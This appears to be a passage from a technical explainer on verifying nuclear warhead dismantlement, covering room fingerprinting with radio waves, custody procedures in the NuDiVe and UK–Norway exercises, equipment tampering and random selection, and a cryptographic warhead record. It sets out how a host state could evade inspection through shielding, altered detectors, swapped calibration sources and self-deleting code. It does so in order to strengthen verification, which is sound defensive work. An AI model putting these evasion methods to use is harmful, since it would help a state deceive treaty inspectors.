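A laser scan records only shapes, so it cannot distinguish a container holding a warhead from an empty one of the same size. Its data may also be easier to forge than video, because they consist only of distances. To plan a trial at a German fuel store, Sequeira and colleagues used a computer model of the hall to simulate what the scanners would record. A host could simulate scans of its own bunker in the same way and generate matching video from the same model. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey of deepfake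 threats, warns that combining sensors is not enough if an attacker coordinates the false data. Sequeira and colleagues put their scanner in a tamper-proof housing and encrypt its data, and a warhead store would need at least these protections.

### A fingerprint of the whole room

*Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses radio waves reflecting around a room and is designed to avoid relying on protected sensors or secret keys at the site. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) had applied the same idea to a computer case, where opening the lid or inserting a probe changes the radio signal between antennas inside.

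For a room, the inspectors install two antennas and a set of metal mirrors that motors can turn. A challenge is a list of angles, one for each mirror. The response is the strength of the signal that reaches the second antenna at 100 different frequencies, and it depends on the mirrors and on everything else in the room. The method works like this:

1. During their only visit, the inspectors seal the room, try a large number of random challenges and record the responses. They keep this list secret.
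2. After they leave, they send the host a challenge from the list. The host has to turn the mirrors, measure the response and return it within a short time.
3. If the response is close enough to the recorded one, they accept it and delete that challenge from the list.
4. They repeat this perhaps once a minute, and mix in random challenges that are not on the list. The host cannot tell which ones the inspectors are able to check.

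Each challenge is unpredictable, like a request for someone on camera to wave. But the correct response depends on the position of every object in the room, not just on one person in one part of the picture.

The team built a prototype in a 6-metre steel shipping container, with empty 55-gallon drums inside and 20 mirrors. Over four weeks, responses to the same challenge stayed much more similar than responses to different challenges. Moving one drum by about 1 mm produced a detectable change, which the team defined as more than three standard deviations above the normal variation. Moving it by 7.5 mm had as much effect as removing it.

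Recording every response in advance would take a host about 15 billion years. Turning a mirror by 44° makes a reliably detectable difference, so each mirror has about eight distinct positions, and 20 mirrors have at least 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations, each of which takes 0.4 seconds to measure. Simulating the radio waves in full would mean solving for about a trillion unknowns within seconds, roughly 1,000 times more than the largest simulations of the time could handle. Building an exact copy of the room would also be very hard, especially if the inspectors left crumpled foil in it.

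A more practical attack is to train a neural network to predict the responses. The team tried this with up to 1.28 million examples. With 16 or 20 mirrors, the network's predictions after about a million examples were not accurate enough to pass. They improved steadily with more data, however, and by extrapolation the team estimated what it would take to succeed:

| Mirrors | Examples needed | Time to collect them |
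|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 3 million | About 2 weeks |
| 20 | About 11 million | About 8 weeks |

Eight weeks is short compared with the years a warhead may spend in storage, and the host has the apparatus in its own bunker. Tobisch and colleagues propose adding more mirrors. If the trend between 16 and 20 mirrors continued, a little over 40 would be enough to withstand ten years of constant measurement. This estimate is rough because it rests on two figures that are themselves extrapolations, and a better network might need fewer examples.

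Nobody had to use the room during the experiment, and the drums were empty. In a real bunker, inspectors would still need seals on the containers, because these radio waves do not pass through closed metal and so reveal little about the contents. The method is also too sensitive for a store in regular use. If staff have to go in to check a warhead, they will probably move something by more than a millimetre, and the inspectors will have to come back and record a new list of responses.

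## Keeping custody while the warhead is taken apart

The chain of custody is weakest during disassembly. Once workers open the warhead's container, the seal no longer protects anything, and the inspectors and their cameras are outside the room. Disassembly also turns one accountable item into several.

Examining the parts afterwards doesn't solve the problem. In the 1960s the United States ran Field Test 34 to find out whether technical measurements could show that fissile material had come from a dismantled weapon. The project's final report concluded that inspectors would almost certainly need some information about the weapon's design (Plant, 2019, *The Disarmament Laboratory*).

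The usual substitute for watching is to treat the disassembly cell as a box with one door and account for the nuclear material in it:

$$M_{\text{before}}+M_{\text{in}}=M_{\text{out}}+M_{\text{left}}$$

Inspectors search the cell before and after the work to check that $M_{\text{before}}$ and $M_{\text{left}}$ are both zero. If they are, all the nuclear material that went in must have come out through the door. The host is likely to keep the actual masses secret, so inspectors normally look for radiation where there should be none and check that it is present where the host says it is.

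Universität Hamburg's *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes such a procedure almost movement by movement. German and French organisers wrote it for a mock dismantlement in Jülich, Germany. The inspectors tell the host's staff where to hold a detector or stick a seal and watch them do it, but do not handle the equipment themselves.

### Preparing the empty cell

The first search is for a spare component that the host could later hand over in place of the warhead's own. Inspectors compare the room with its building plan, because a wall thicker than it should be may contain a cavity. One of the host's staff then moves a neutron detector slowly over the surfaces. A gamma camera, which marks sources of radiation on a picture of the room, also records for an hour from an agreed spot. In the first NuDiVe exercise, in 2019, staff swept the walls and floor for gamma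 rays by hand. The camera is less prone to human error and covers awkward places more easily, according to Universität Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*.

A weak source can still go undetected. Suppose the neutron detector picks up 0.3 counts a second from the background, or 9 counts in a 30-second measurement. The normal random variation is about $\sqrt{9}=3$ counts. The Jülich procedure treats a reading as suspicious if it exceeds the background by more than twice this variation, which here means more than 15 counts. A hidden source would have to add about 0.2 counts a second to have an even chance of reaching that level. A source that adds 0.2 counts a second at one metre would add about 0.8 at half a metre, so the sweep has to be slow and close to the surface.

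Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) found in a joint exercise that it helps if inspectors can walk around the outside of the area they are searching. Buildings with earth piled heavily against them are harder to search because the earth could conceal cavities.

The host's tools are a harder problem. Their shapes may reveal how the weapon comes apart, so the host covers them. Inspectors cannot look under the covers, and they cannot seal the tools because the workers need them. A cover could hide a shielded spare component, or an empty shielded box for carrying the real component away. Norway and the United Kingdom had no solution to this.

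Once the cell appears to be empty, the inspectors secure every way out except the monitored door. They have adhesive seals put on vents, hatches, drains and cupboards. Each seal has a patch of reflective particles that inspectors can later compare in photographs. Cameras can watch an unused door or a ceiling, where they are unlikely to film anything secret. These measures should reveal whether the host has passed a component through a side opening, if the inspectors have found all the openings and the seals stay on.

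Sealing is slow. For each seal, one host employee sticks it on, adds the particles and reads out its number, while another photographs it from about 30 cm away. One inspector directs them and another writes everything down. The NuDiVe evaluators thought the inspectors had sealed far too much because the inspectors had not been told roughly how big the nuclear component was, and so could not tell, for instance, whether it would fit through an air hose. Giving inspectors a rough size would save hours, but it would also reveal information about the weapon.

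### Admitting the warhead

Everything that enters the cell now has to pass the portal monitor. The one at Jülich had two pillars with neutron and gamma detectors, and a person or container stood between them for 20 seconds. The alarm must go off for the warhead's container but not for people, tools or empty containers. If the warhead's container does not set it off, the two sides have a dispute to settle.

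The monitor's laptop could display sensitive measurements, so the host keeps it closed whenever nuclear material is within 30 metres. The inspectors see only the alarm lamps. Host staff also sweep the empty containers with hand-held neutron and gamma detectors.

These checks should reveal a non-radioactive dummy, or a spare pit smuggled in with the empty containers. But an alarm lamp cannot distinguish a warhead from another radioactive object, or a warhead alone from a warhead with a spare pit beside it. Inspectors therefore check the container's tag and seal and compare its radiation with a template, a stored record of the gamma rays from the item they measured earlier. An unshielded extra component should change the reading. Then the warhead goes into the cell and the inspectors leave.

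### Checking everything that leaves

The portal monitor then checks every person, tool and bag of scrap that comes out. The Jülich monitor could detect 50 grams or more of plutonium without significant shielding. To get an unshielded 4 kg pit past it, the host would have to cut the pit into pieces of less than 50 grams and make more than 80 trips.

Shielding is an easier way to cheat. The fraction of gamma rays of a given energy that pass straight through a layer of thickness $x$ is

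$$\frac{I}{I_0}=e^{-\mu x}$$

where $\mu$ depends on the material and the energy of the rays. One centimetre of lead lets through about 8% of a prominent gamma ray from plutonium-239, but less than a hundred-thousandth of the main one from uranium-235.

Plutonium also emits neutrons, which pass easily through lead. To stop them, the host would need a thick layer of hydrogen-rich material, such as polyethylene. A package that blocks both kinds of radiation is bulky, so using both kinds of detector makes smuggling plutonium much harder. Highly enriched uranium emits very few neutrons, so a lead-lined toolbox might get it past both detectors. The UK–Norway and NuDiVe exercises simulated only plutonium, although many warheads contain uranium components too.

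Inspectors check containers of declared non-nuclear parts more closely with hand-held detectors, to catch any nuclear component that the host has listed as something else. Shielding can defeat this check as well, but inspectors can look for shielding by putting a source of known strength on one side of the container and measuring how much of its radiation reaches the other. One centimetre of lead would cut the main gamma ray from a caesium-137 source to about 28% of its original intensity, which is easy to notice.

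The UN Institute for Disarmament Research tested a caesium-137 reference source at Menzingen in March 2023. Open Nuclear Network (2023) reports that the measurements showed no material or significant shielding in an empty container, and an anomaly in one that held depleted uranium projectiles. The check is simplest when the container should be empty. Warhead parts contain metal that also absorbs radiation, so inspectors checking a container of them would need to know roughly how much absorption to expect.

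The nuclear components go into containers. Staff should tag and seal these containers before moving them out of the cell, so that any later opening or exchange will show. If workers have already swapped the pit for another, the seal will protect the wrong pit and a template made at this point will describe it.

The host could also give a false count of the components. It could declare that a container holds both the pit and the uranium subassembly when it holds only the pit, and the container would set off the alarm either way. Inspectors need to know how many nuclear components to expect and be able to confirm that each is there, and both depend on what the host is willing to declare. In the UK–Norway exercise, the host had not declared the mass of plutonium, so the inspectors' instrument could not check that all of it was present.

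Finally, the inspectors search the empty cell again and check the seals on the vents and hatches. They should find a component that the host has left behind to collect later, but they may miss one that is well shielded and under a covered tool, because the second search has the same blind spots as the first.

### The UK–Norway visit of June 2009

Norway and the United Kingdom tried out much of this procedure at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. They swapped roles: the Norwegians played a nuclear state called Torland, and the British played inspectors from non-nuclear Luvania. Torland was dismantling a gravity bomb called Odin, with a cobalt-60 source standing in for its plutonium. A joint team had been planning the exercise since 2007, and the inspectors had made a familiarisation visit in December 2008.

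The notional dismantlement took several days. At agreed points the hosts presented the nuclear component in a new sealed container, and the component spent each night in a secured store. The inspectors searched and sealed the rooms, and had people, equipment and containers monitored as they entered and left. They measured the component four times with a detector that showed only a green or red light, and each time it confirmed the declared material. Any other container could leave only if it was free of radiation.

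The inspectors made their own tags by mixing ordinary glitter into an adhesive and spreading it on seals supplied by the host. They checked the tags by switching quickly between old and new photographs, which worked very well. But some seals began to peel off the painted walls, and others were hard to photograph well because of where they were placed. The vehicles were almost impossible to seal to the inspectors' satisfaction. Searching and sealing took a long time, and the inspectors later wished they had stopped to think about how the host might cheat instead of rushing to finish.

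Torland didn't have enough staff to escort the inspectors and help them with their work. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts, and some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. In a real weapons plant, this would endanger the host's secrets. A limit on the number of people in a room may prevent the host from adding staff. The host would then have to admit fewer inspectors, and the inspection would take longer.

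The inspectors nevertheless reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process. The organisers noted several moments when the host could have diverted material, but doubted that a host would take the risk, because the opportunities were unpredictable and unlikely to recur. This argument seems weaker for a programme that dismantles hundreds of warheads, because a host could keep a shielded box ready and wait for an opportunity.

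Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that inspectors should be able to maintain custody through dismantlement with high confidence once the technology had developed further. They wanted inspectors to plan radiation checks, seals and cameras as one system with several layers. The exercise could not show how well the layers worked together, because the cameras were partly imaginary and nobody checked the host's equipment for tampering. It also did not test the neutron detectors, because the cobalt-60 in the mock weapon emits no neutrons.

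### LETTERPRESS, October 2017

The next exercise, LETTERPRESS, was more realistic but did not include a disassembly cell. The United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and Sweden held it at RAF Honington, a former British nuclear weapons base. Plant writes that it lasted two weeks and used realistic handling procedures and real cases and containers from the WE177, a retired British bomb. In the scenario, a state was withdrawing warheads from deployment, and inspectors did not follow them through dismantlement.

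In the LETTERPRESS exercise, the four countries tested custody during storage and transport, according to their statement on Sweden Abroad, the website of Sweden's diplomatic missions. They also practised giving inspectors limited access to a weapons site and checking that the site's declaration was complete. The exercise therefore provides evidence about custody on the way to the dismantlement plant.

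It is hard to tell how strong that evidence is. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) reported a successful monitoring result and said that nuclear and non-nuclear states could both contribute. But in October 2019 Plant noted that the partners had given only very general briefings and, unlike the UK–Norway team, had published no detailed report. Without a record of staff numbers, mistakes and disputed readings, outsiders cannot judge how close the inspectors came to losing track of a weapon.

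The partners had wanted an exercise they could repeat, but Plant thought the cost made this unlikely. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the partners used the lessons to set up two lines of further work, one on verification strategies and one on technologies.

### NuDiVe, April 2022

Inspectors refused to confirm the dismantlement in a five-day exercise at Jülich that involved experts from 11 countries. Organisers and participants spent thousands of hours on the exercise. The mock warhead was a radioactive solution that imitated about 50 grams of plutonium. In the scenario, workers had already removed the high explosive, so the warhead was dismantled, by the US Energy Department's definition, before the exercise began.

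Four of the six inspectors had little or no experience of verification. The pandemic had prevented the teams from meeting beforehand, and many participants did not know the full procedure. The teams also had a shorter checklist, which sometimes gave a different number of inspectors for the same task, and they argued about this for days. The hosts at first insisted on the lower number. The inspectors objected that someone working alone would have no witness in a dispute, and that they were overheating in their protective suits. The hosts eventually allowed a "floating" inspector, who would look after the others and give a second opinion when asked.

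After a day and a half of training and an afternoon of negotiations, the teams spent Wednesday checking and applying seals and testing equipment. On Thursday they searched the cell, confirmed the warhead's template, moved the warhead inside and carried out the notional disassembly.

The procedure required staff to put an electronic seal on the nuclear container immediately, inside the cell, but the teams agreed to deal with the other containers first. A host then proposed taking the unsealed nuclear container to the equipment room and sealing it there. The inspector present agreed without asking the team leader. Nobody had searched that room for nuclear material or sealed its openings, because no nuclear material was supposed to go there.

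The two teams gave different accounts of what happened:

| Question | Hosts | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the container leave the cell unsealed? | The hosts mistakenly thought that the only laptop for the seal was in the equipment room | The hosts had kept inspectors out of the cell and then told one of them to move the container |
| Was the container ever unattended? | No, an inspector always had it in sight | Yes, video showed it alone while the inspector and several hosts talked in the corridor |
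| What did the cameras miss? | Some footage was missing because of technical errors | The only camera with a view of the container went blank for about 20 minutes |
| Could the host have diverted material? | No | The inspectors could not rule it out |

Universität Hamburg describes a shorter camera failure, in which one of the room's two cameras stopped working for a few minutes. The inspectors' account of whether the container was unattended seems stronger, because they had reviewed the video. The video reassured them somewhat, since it showed nobody approaching the container while it was alone. But it also showed a host leaning over the container later, while up to six hosts were in the room and the only inspector was busy with the seal.

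The later checks could not restore the chain of custody. The container had gone through the portal monitor on a cart, but it was supposed to set off the alarm, so an alarm could not reveal extra material stuck to the cart. By the time the inspectors found the gap in the video and wanted to measure the cart separately, the cart and container had left the building. The new template recorded whatever was in the container after the incident, and there was no earlier template of the separated component to compare it with. The evaluators did not trust the seal either, because the first laptop failed while connected to it and the hosts supplied a replacement laptop that nobody had checked.

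The hosts were surprised by the verdict and asked the treaty's commission to review it. The organisers concluded that the teams should have prepared most carefully for moving the warhead and sealing the nuclear container, because staff can retake a bad photograph or repeat a radiation sweep but can hardly correct a mistake in moving or sealing by doing it again. The evaluators added that inspectors should always work in pairs, and that each team needed better communication between its leader and the people in the controlled area.

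The evaluators of the 2019 exercise asked for more flexibility, and the organisers provided it in 2022. The 2022 evaluators then recommended following the procedures more strictly. They still thought the basic approach was sound, and the incident partly supports this, since the procedure called for sealing the container in a room the inspectors had already searched.

The British inspectors in 2009 reported high confidence even though the organisers had noted several opportunities for diversion. The inspectors at Jülich withheld their confidence mainly because of one such opportunity. The two teams may have had different standards. Norway and the United Kingdom had already asked for a way to measure confidence, and without one, a verdict depends partly on who the inspectors are.

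### Exercises without a cheat

The published accounts of these exercises describe no planned diversion. The exercises can show that a procedure is slow, confusing or easy to get wrong, but not how often it would catch a host trying to cheat. The hosts also wanted the inspection to succeed, whereas a dishonest host could spend years building a hidden cavity, altering a detector or working out which inspector is most likely to agree to a change of plan.

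Adding a secret attempt at cheating to each exercise would help show how often inspectors miss cheating, but a useful estimate would require many exercises. Even if inspectors caught the cheating in ten exercises out of ten, the true chance of missing it could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Ten exercises on the scale of NuDiVe would take tens of thousands of hours of work, and the result would apply only to the methods of cheating that the organisers thought of.

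Another limitation is that the mock weapons contain no high explosive. In a real cell, the explosive would restrict the equipment and the number of people allowed. The US–UK exercise of 2011 was more realistic. Plant writes that it took place in a working British weapons plant and that the mock weapon contained real fissile material and simulated explosive.

The organisers still thought role-play was worthwhile. Norway and the United Kingdom wrote that people who work only in a laboratory easily lose perspective, and the inspectors valued the chance to find weaknesses in the field, such as peeling seals and a shortage of escorts. Benz and colleagues argued that role-play lets researchers examine a problem from several sides.

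Exercises can also change what participants believe about each other. Norwegian participants told Plant that a more realistic exercise in Britain in December 2010 had convinced them that British security concerns were genuine. A senior Swedish participant in LETTERPRESS said they had "learned more in that two weeks than in any other two weeks" of their life.

Exercises can also reveal friction between hosts and inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes a host team that wanted an equal part in authentication. The inspectors found its requests intrusive and controlling, and their refusals made the hosts doubt that the inspectors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

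The NuDiVe evaluators recommended a full rehearsal and better training before the next exercise. Some of that training could take place online. HAW Hamburg's *Disarmament Verification in Virtual Reality* (2022) presents an online version of NuDiVe in which several users can practise with virtual seals, cameras and portal monitors.

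## Trusting equipment and records that the host can touch

At Jülich, the evaluators distrusted a seal partly because the hosts had supplied an unchecked replacement laptop. Any reader, camera or detector in a weapons plant can cause the same doubt, because the host controls the building.

The host also has good reasons to refuse equipment that inspectors bring. Gerdes and colleagues point out that the safety evaluation of a device for use in a weapons plant works best if it starts during design. Evaluating a finished foreign detector would take far longer, and the host would suspect that it contained hidden spying devices. Gerdes and colleagues expected the United States and Russia to insist on equipment supplied by the host or by both sides together. The inspectors would then worry that the host had altered it to always report compliance.

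*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise used under New START. Inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly take it apart during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and stored it between uses. The inspectors mostly checked the neutron detector by holding a radioactive source near it and seeing whether the count rose. They did little or nothing to check the counter's software for tampering. This was probably good enough for a detector used mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear, but a detector that confirms the presence of a warhead would be more complicated and would handle secret data.

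### Two checks on the same device

Equipment certification is the host's check that a device is safe and leaks no secrets, while equipment authentication is the inspectors' check that it does only what it is supposed to do. PNNL, a US national laboratory, notes that the IAEA uses "authentication" for data and calls the equipment check "vulnerability assessment". *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) uses "authentication" for both. Under that definition, inspectors also need to know that the data came from the right device in the right period, and that nobody has changed them since.

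MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that the two checks conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private. A host that went last could alter the device, and inspectors who went last could add a transmitter. The host wants total confidence, while the inspectors ask only for "appropriate" confidence. The inspectors do not necessarily have to give way, though, because either side can veto a design, and under a reciprocal treaty each host will later be the inspector.

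Custody therefore has to cover inspection equipment as well as warheads. *Confirmation of Nuclear Treaty Limited Items* (MacArthur, Hauck and Smith, 2013) includes the measuring system and its calibration sources, which are radioactive samples of known strength that inspectors use to check a detector. Seals and their readers need the same protection. A seal that the host altered before it was fitted might not record an opening, and a reader with altered software could display an old picture of the seal.

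Calibration sources are easy to overlook. Suppose a source should produce 1,000 counts a second, but the host has swapped it for one half as strong. The inspectors adjust the detector until it shows 1,000. The detector now doubles every reading, so an object with half the declared plutonium could pass.

Even a genuine source may be a weak test. A realistic source for a warhead detector would contain kilograms of plutonium or uranium and would have to stay in the host's facility. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron found it hard to imagine how inspectors could put such a source in the detector without the host knowing which source it was. A host that knew could make a rigged detector give the expected answer. An electronic pulse generator could imitate the signals, but it would not test the detectors themselves.

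### Choose or keep

Inspectors usually put seals on their own equipment too, as Baker notes. Vavrek and colleagues assume that a state could defeat most seals, locks and passwords without detection, so they would not rely on this alone. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron proposed a procedure that gives both sides a private examination, but of different copies:

1. The two sides design the equipment together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
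2. The host certifies several more copies.
3. The inspectors pick one at random for use and at least one to take home. The rest go into storage under both sides' seals, as spares.
4. The inspectors examine their copy at home, for as long as they like.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy at the site.
6. They use it on the warhead.

During joint design, neither side may include a part that the other does not fully understand. This rule is easier to follow because both sides want equipment that is simple, modular and completely documented. Russian and US laboratories partly tested joint development on a detector called AVNG.

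The sealed spares matter when equipment fails. A jointly sealed spare laptop at Jülich would have given the inspectors a replacement with a known history, though they would still have had to trust the seal on its box.

Gerdes and colleagues used a version of random selection called "choose or keep" in the Los Alamos demonstrations. The host presents several identical seals. At the last moment, the inspectors choose which one goes on the container, and they can take home one or more of the others. Under a companion rule, "keep the used parts", they can also take the chosen seal after it has been used. A treaty might limit how often inspectors use these rights, especially for expensive equipment.

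A host can give up a used seal because it contains no secrets. The host is unlikely to release a detector that has measured a warhead, since it may still hold sensitive data. Inspectors can examine an unused copy of the detector instead.

The same idea can protect the host. To test the infrared receivers at Pantex, Gerdes and colleagues suggested that inspectors bring their own tags in a shielded, soundproof box, closed with a seal from the host. On camera, staff would open the box and hold up the tag the inspectors requested. The host would then keep all the tags to look for spying devices, and the inspectors would get the used seal. In a scheme described by Engel and Danagoulian, the inspectors supply several copies of the equipment, the host may take apart all but two, and the two sides use the last two interchangeably. If the inspectors supplied ten copies and bugged one, the host would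 have a 20% chance of missing it.

MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, warn against treating random selection as a cure-all. Inspectors still have to examine the equipment, although they can do it in their own laboratory, where they have time to reverse-engineer the equipment. Random selection also creates a new custody problem, because the copy in use and the copy going home must both stay unchanged after the inspectors choose them. A host could replace the chosen seal with a bad one on the way to the container, or replace a bad seal in the inspectors' luggage with a good one.

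Smaller modules help with transport and cost. The Los Alamos team described a neutron detector made of six polyethylene slabs, which would let inspectors take home one slab instead of the whole instrument. But very small parts are harder to keep track of.

### How many copies to take home

Suppose the host has altered one seal out of $n$. If the inspectors choose at random, the chance that they install the altered one is $1/n$, or 10% for ten seals.

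The host can improve those odds by altering more seals, but the inspectors are then more likely to take one home. If the host has altered $m$ of $N$ seals and the inspectors take home $k$, the chance that they miss all the altered ones is

$$P(\text{miss})=\frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ seals, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose only good ones. For ten seals, with five altered and three taken home, the chance that all three are good is 10/120, or about 8%. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, uses the same formula for election audits, with precincts in place of seals.

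To cheat successfully, the host also needs an altered seal on the container. If the inspectors install one seal and take home $k$ of the others, the chance of both is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{m}{N}\times\frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N-1}{k}}$$

For ten seals, with three taken home:

| Altered seals | Chance that the inspectors take one home | Chance that an altered seal is installed and none goes home |
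|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 71% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 92% | 6% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% |

The host does best by altering two seals, but even then it is four times as likely to be caught as to succeed. If it tried this on ten containers, its chance of never being caught would be about 1 in 2,000. Keeping the used seals as well would expose the altered seal that was installed, but perhaps only after workers had dismantled whatever was in the container.

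These figures assume that the choice is random and that the examination always finds an alteration. Rolling dice in front of both sides would make the choice random, but the examination is harder to guarantee. If it finds an alteration only half the time, the chance of a miss rises from 8% to 41%. If the host has altered all ten seals in the same way, comparing them with each other will not reveal the alteration, and the inspectors will need a trusted reference copy. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, warned that a state might tamper with the whole population from which inspectors draw their sample.

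Inspectors also need a large sample when the host has altered only a few items in a large batch. Aslam and colleagues calculated that inspectors have to examine 103 items out of 400 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten bad ones. Slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory describe random selection as "complex and expensive" and recommend it only when necessary.

### Testing before and after

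Vavrek and colleagues proposed a test for equipment that inspectors lend to the host and later get back. The test is modeled on fuzz testing, in which programmers feed random inputs to software to find bugs. Before handing over a radiation detector, the inspectors run it with a secret, random series of settings, such as voltages and measurement times, and save the results. When the detector comes back, they repeat the series and compare the new results with the saved ones.

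Radioactive decay is random, so the results never match exactly. For each pair of measurements, the team calculated

$$\chi^2/\nu=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{(p_j-p'_j)^2}{p_j+p'_j}$$

where $p_j$ and $p'_j$ are the numbers of gamma rays recorded in energy channel $j$ before and after, and $J$ is 1,024. If nothing has changed, the score should be close to 1. If tampering raised every channel from 1,000 counts to 1,100, it would add nearly 5 to the score.

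In one of the team's simulated attacks, the host removes 10% of a weapon's fissile material and adds code that duplicates a random 10% of the detected gamma rays. The code replaces functions in a widely used software library, so inspectors would not find it by checking the measurement program. It also runs only during the expected hours of the inspection, so a test on another day would miss it unless the inspectors also changed the computer's clock.

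The method detected both attacks the team tried. But a more careful attacker could write code that deletes itself after the inspection, so the inspectors might need to repeat the test before measuring the warhead. They also have to get the equipment back before the host can undo its changes.

### A device with 500 parts

A device with few enough parts can be examined completely. A modern chip has millions of components, each about 50 nanometres across, which is too small for X-ray imaging. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a measuring circuit built from about 500 ordinary resistors, transistors and other parts. The circuit has no software, and its parts are large enough to X-ray, test on a bench or cut open.

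The circuit counts neutrons that have passed through an object. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, and a neutron's arrival time reveals its energy. Earlier versions of the technique recorded the full spectrum, which might give away details of the weapon's design. The new circuit lets signals through only during two agreed time windows and shows the count in binary on a row of lights. The host also places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, so inspectors cannot work out the design from the counts. In a test, highly enriched uranium plates served as the genuine item and depleted uranium plates as the fake. Repeated measurements of the genuine item agreed, and the fake gave a different result.

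Only 15 parts carry the raw signal. This mainly helps the host, which can concentrate on those parts when it looks for leaks. The inspectors have to check the other parts too, because a faulty counter or a wrongly set time window would also give a false result.

Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a bad component during manufacture or shipping. They did not work out a procedure for certifying the circuit, or for checking the detector, its power supply and its cables. A host could therefore tamper with the detector without touching any of the 500 parts.

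*An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) reports that researchers had already been working on authentication and certification for about 30 years. In 2024, Vavrek and colleagues still called authentication an open problem.

### Making a record hard to rewrite

Inspectors also depend on the host's account of where each warhead has been. Cryptography can make this account very difficult to change later, even if the host keeps it on its own computers.

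A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same hash. Inspectors who hold the hash of a document can therefore tell later whether the host has shown them the same document.

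A hash alone may not keep a secret, though. If a warhead could be at any of 50 sites, the inspectors could hash all 50 names and see which one matched. A commitment prevents this by adding a secret random number $r$ to the message $m$:

$$C=H(r\,\|\,m)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. The host sends $C$ now and reveals $r$ and $m$ later. Until then the inspectors cannot work out the message, and the host cannot replace it with another.

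A digital signature shows who sent a message. The sender calculates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A host cannot plausibly deny making a declaration that it signed, unless it claims that someone stole its key. As with signed camera pictures, a valid signature does not show that the content is true.

### The Warhead Passport

Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, combine these tools in a "Warhead Passport", a confidential history of one warhead. Each entry describes an event, such as a move or a repair. It lists the time, place, status, operation and staff involved, along with the identifiers of some components. The protocol works like this:

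1. When something happens to a warhead, the host creates a new entry. It includes the commitment to that warhead's previous entry, which links the two.
2. The host hashes each field with its own secret random value. It then hashes the results in pairs, and the new results in pairs, until one value is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final value is the commitment to the whole entry.
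3. The host produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the new entry follows the treaty's rules without revealing what it says. The rules might require a journey to take a plausible time or dismantlement to happen at a permitted site.
4. The other side checks the proof and stores the commitment.
5. At agreed intervals, the other side chooses some commitments and asks to see particular fields. The host reveals them, along with enough hashes from the tree to show that they belong to the original entry.

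The host can reveal a lot by answering one question. In an example from Perry and Zhukov, Russia asks about one commitment and learns that it records maintenance at Pantex, and the host also reveals the link to the previous entry. Because the treaty's rules limit what can come before maintenance, Russia can infer that the warhead was already at Pantex and marked inactive.

The protocol allows for accidents. If a blizzard delays a train by 24 hours, for example, and the journey takes longer than permitted, the host cannot produce the normal proof. The host then marks the entry as an exception and explains why, and the other side can accept the explanation or refer it to the treaty's commission.

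Neither government trusts the other's cryptographic standards, so the protocol runs a US and a Russian hash function on the same data and joins the results. Forging an entry would require breaking both. Secrecy is less well protected, because a weakness in either function that exposed its input would leak the data. The zero-knowledge proofs depend on numbers generated at the start. Anyone who knew the random values behind those numbers could forge proofs, so the two sides would have to generate the numbers jointly, much as they would design a detector.

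In tests, the host's calculations took about 37 minutes per entry, and the other side could check the proof in less than 25 milliseconds. Perry and Zhukov estimate that 10,000 entries a day for 30 years would need only 22.3 gigabytes of storage. To process that many entries a day, the host would need about 260 computers like the one in the test, running all day. A hash function designed for such proofs would cut the work considerably, but it would not be either government's standard hash function.

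If the host changes an old entry, the entry's commitment will no longer match the one the other side has stored, and the link from the next entry will also break. The host therefore has to settle on its account before it knows what inspectors will ask or where they will go. A false history is then harder to maintain because it has to agree with every later inspection and satellite image.

None of this shows that an entry was true when the host made it. Suppose the host replaces a warhead with a decoy the day before a truck takes the container to Pantex. The database records a permitted journey of a plausible length. The proof is valid, the chain is unbroken, and a later challenge will reveal exactly what the host entered. A warhead that the host never declared also has no passport.

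Perry and Zhukov rely on each country's existing inventory database to provide true entries. They argue that a state needs accurate records to avoid losing a weapon, and that foreign intelligence might expose false ones. But a host could keep an accurate database for itself and supply the protocol with entries from an edited copy. Perry and Zhukov think keeping two sets of records would increase the risk of losing track of weapons. That risk seems a strong deterrent to hiding hundreds of warheads around the country, but a weak one to hiding five in a single guarded bunker.

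The passport's published list of fields does not include a tag or seal number. Adding a hash of the tag's reference image would let inspectors link an entry to a particular container. They would still need a reader they trusted to take the image, and an intact seal to link the container to the warhead inside.

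## How tags and seals fail, and what an alarm means

Inspectors take an intact seal as evidence that a container has stayed closed. Starting in the early 1990s, the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos tried to defeat seals that governments and companies were using, and it found a way to defeat every one it studied.
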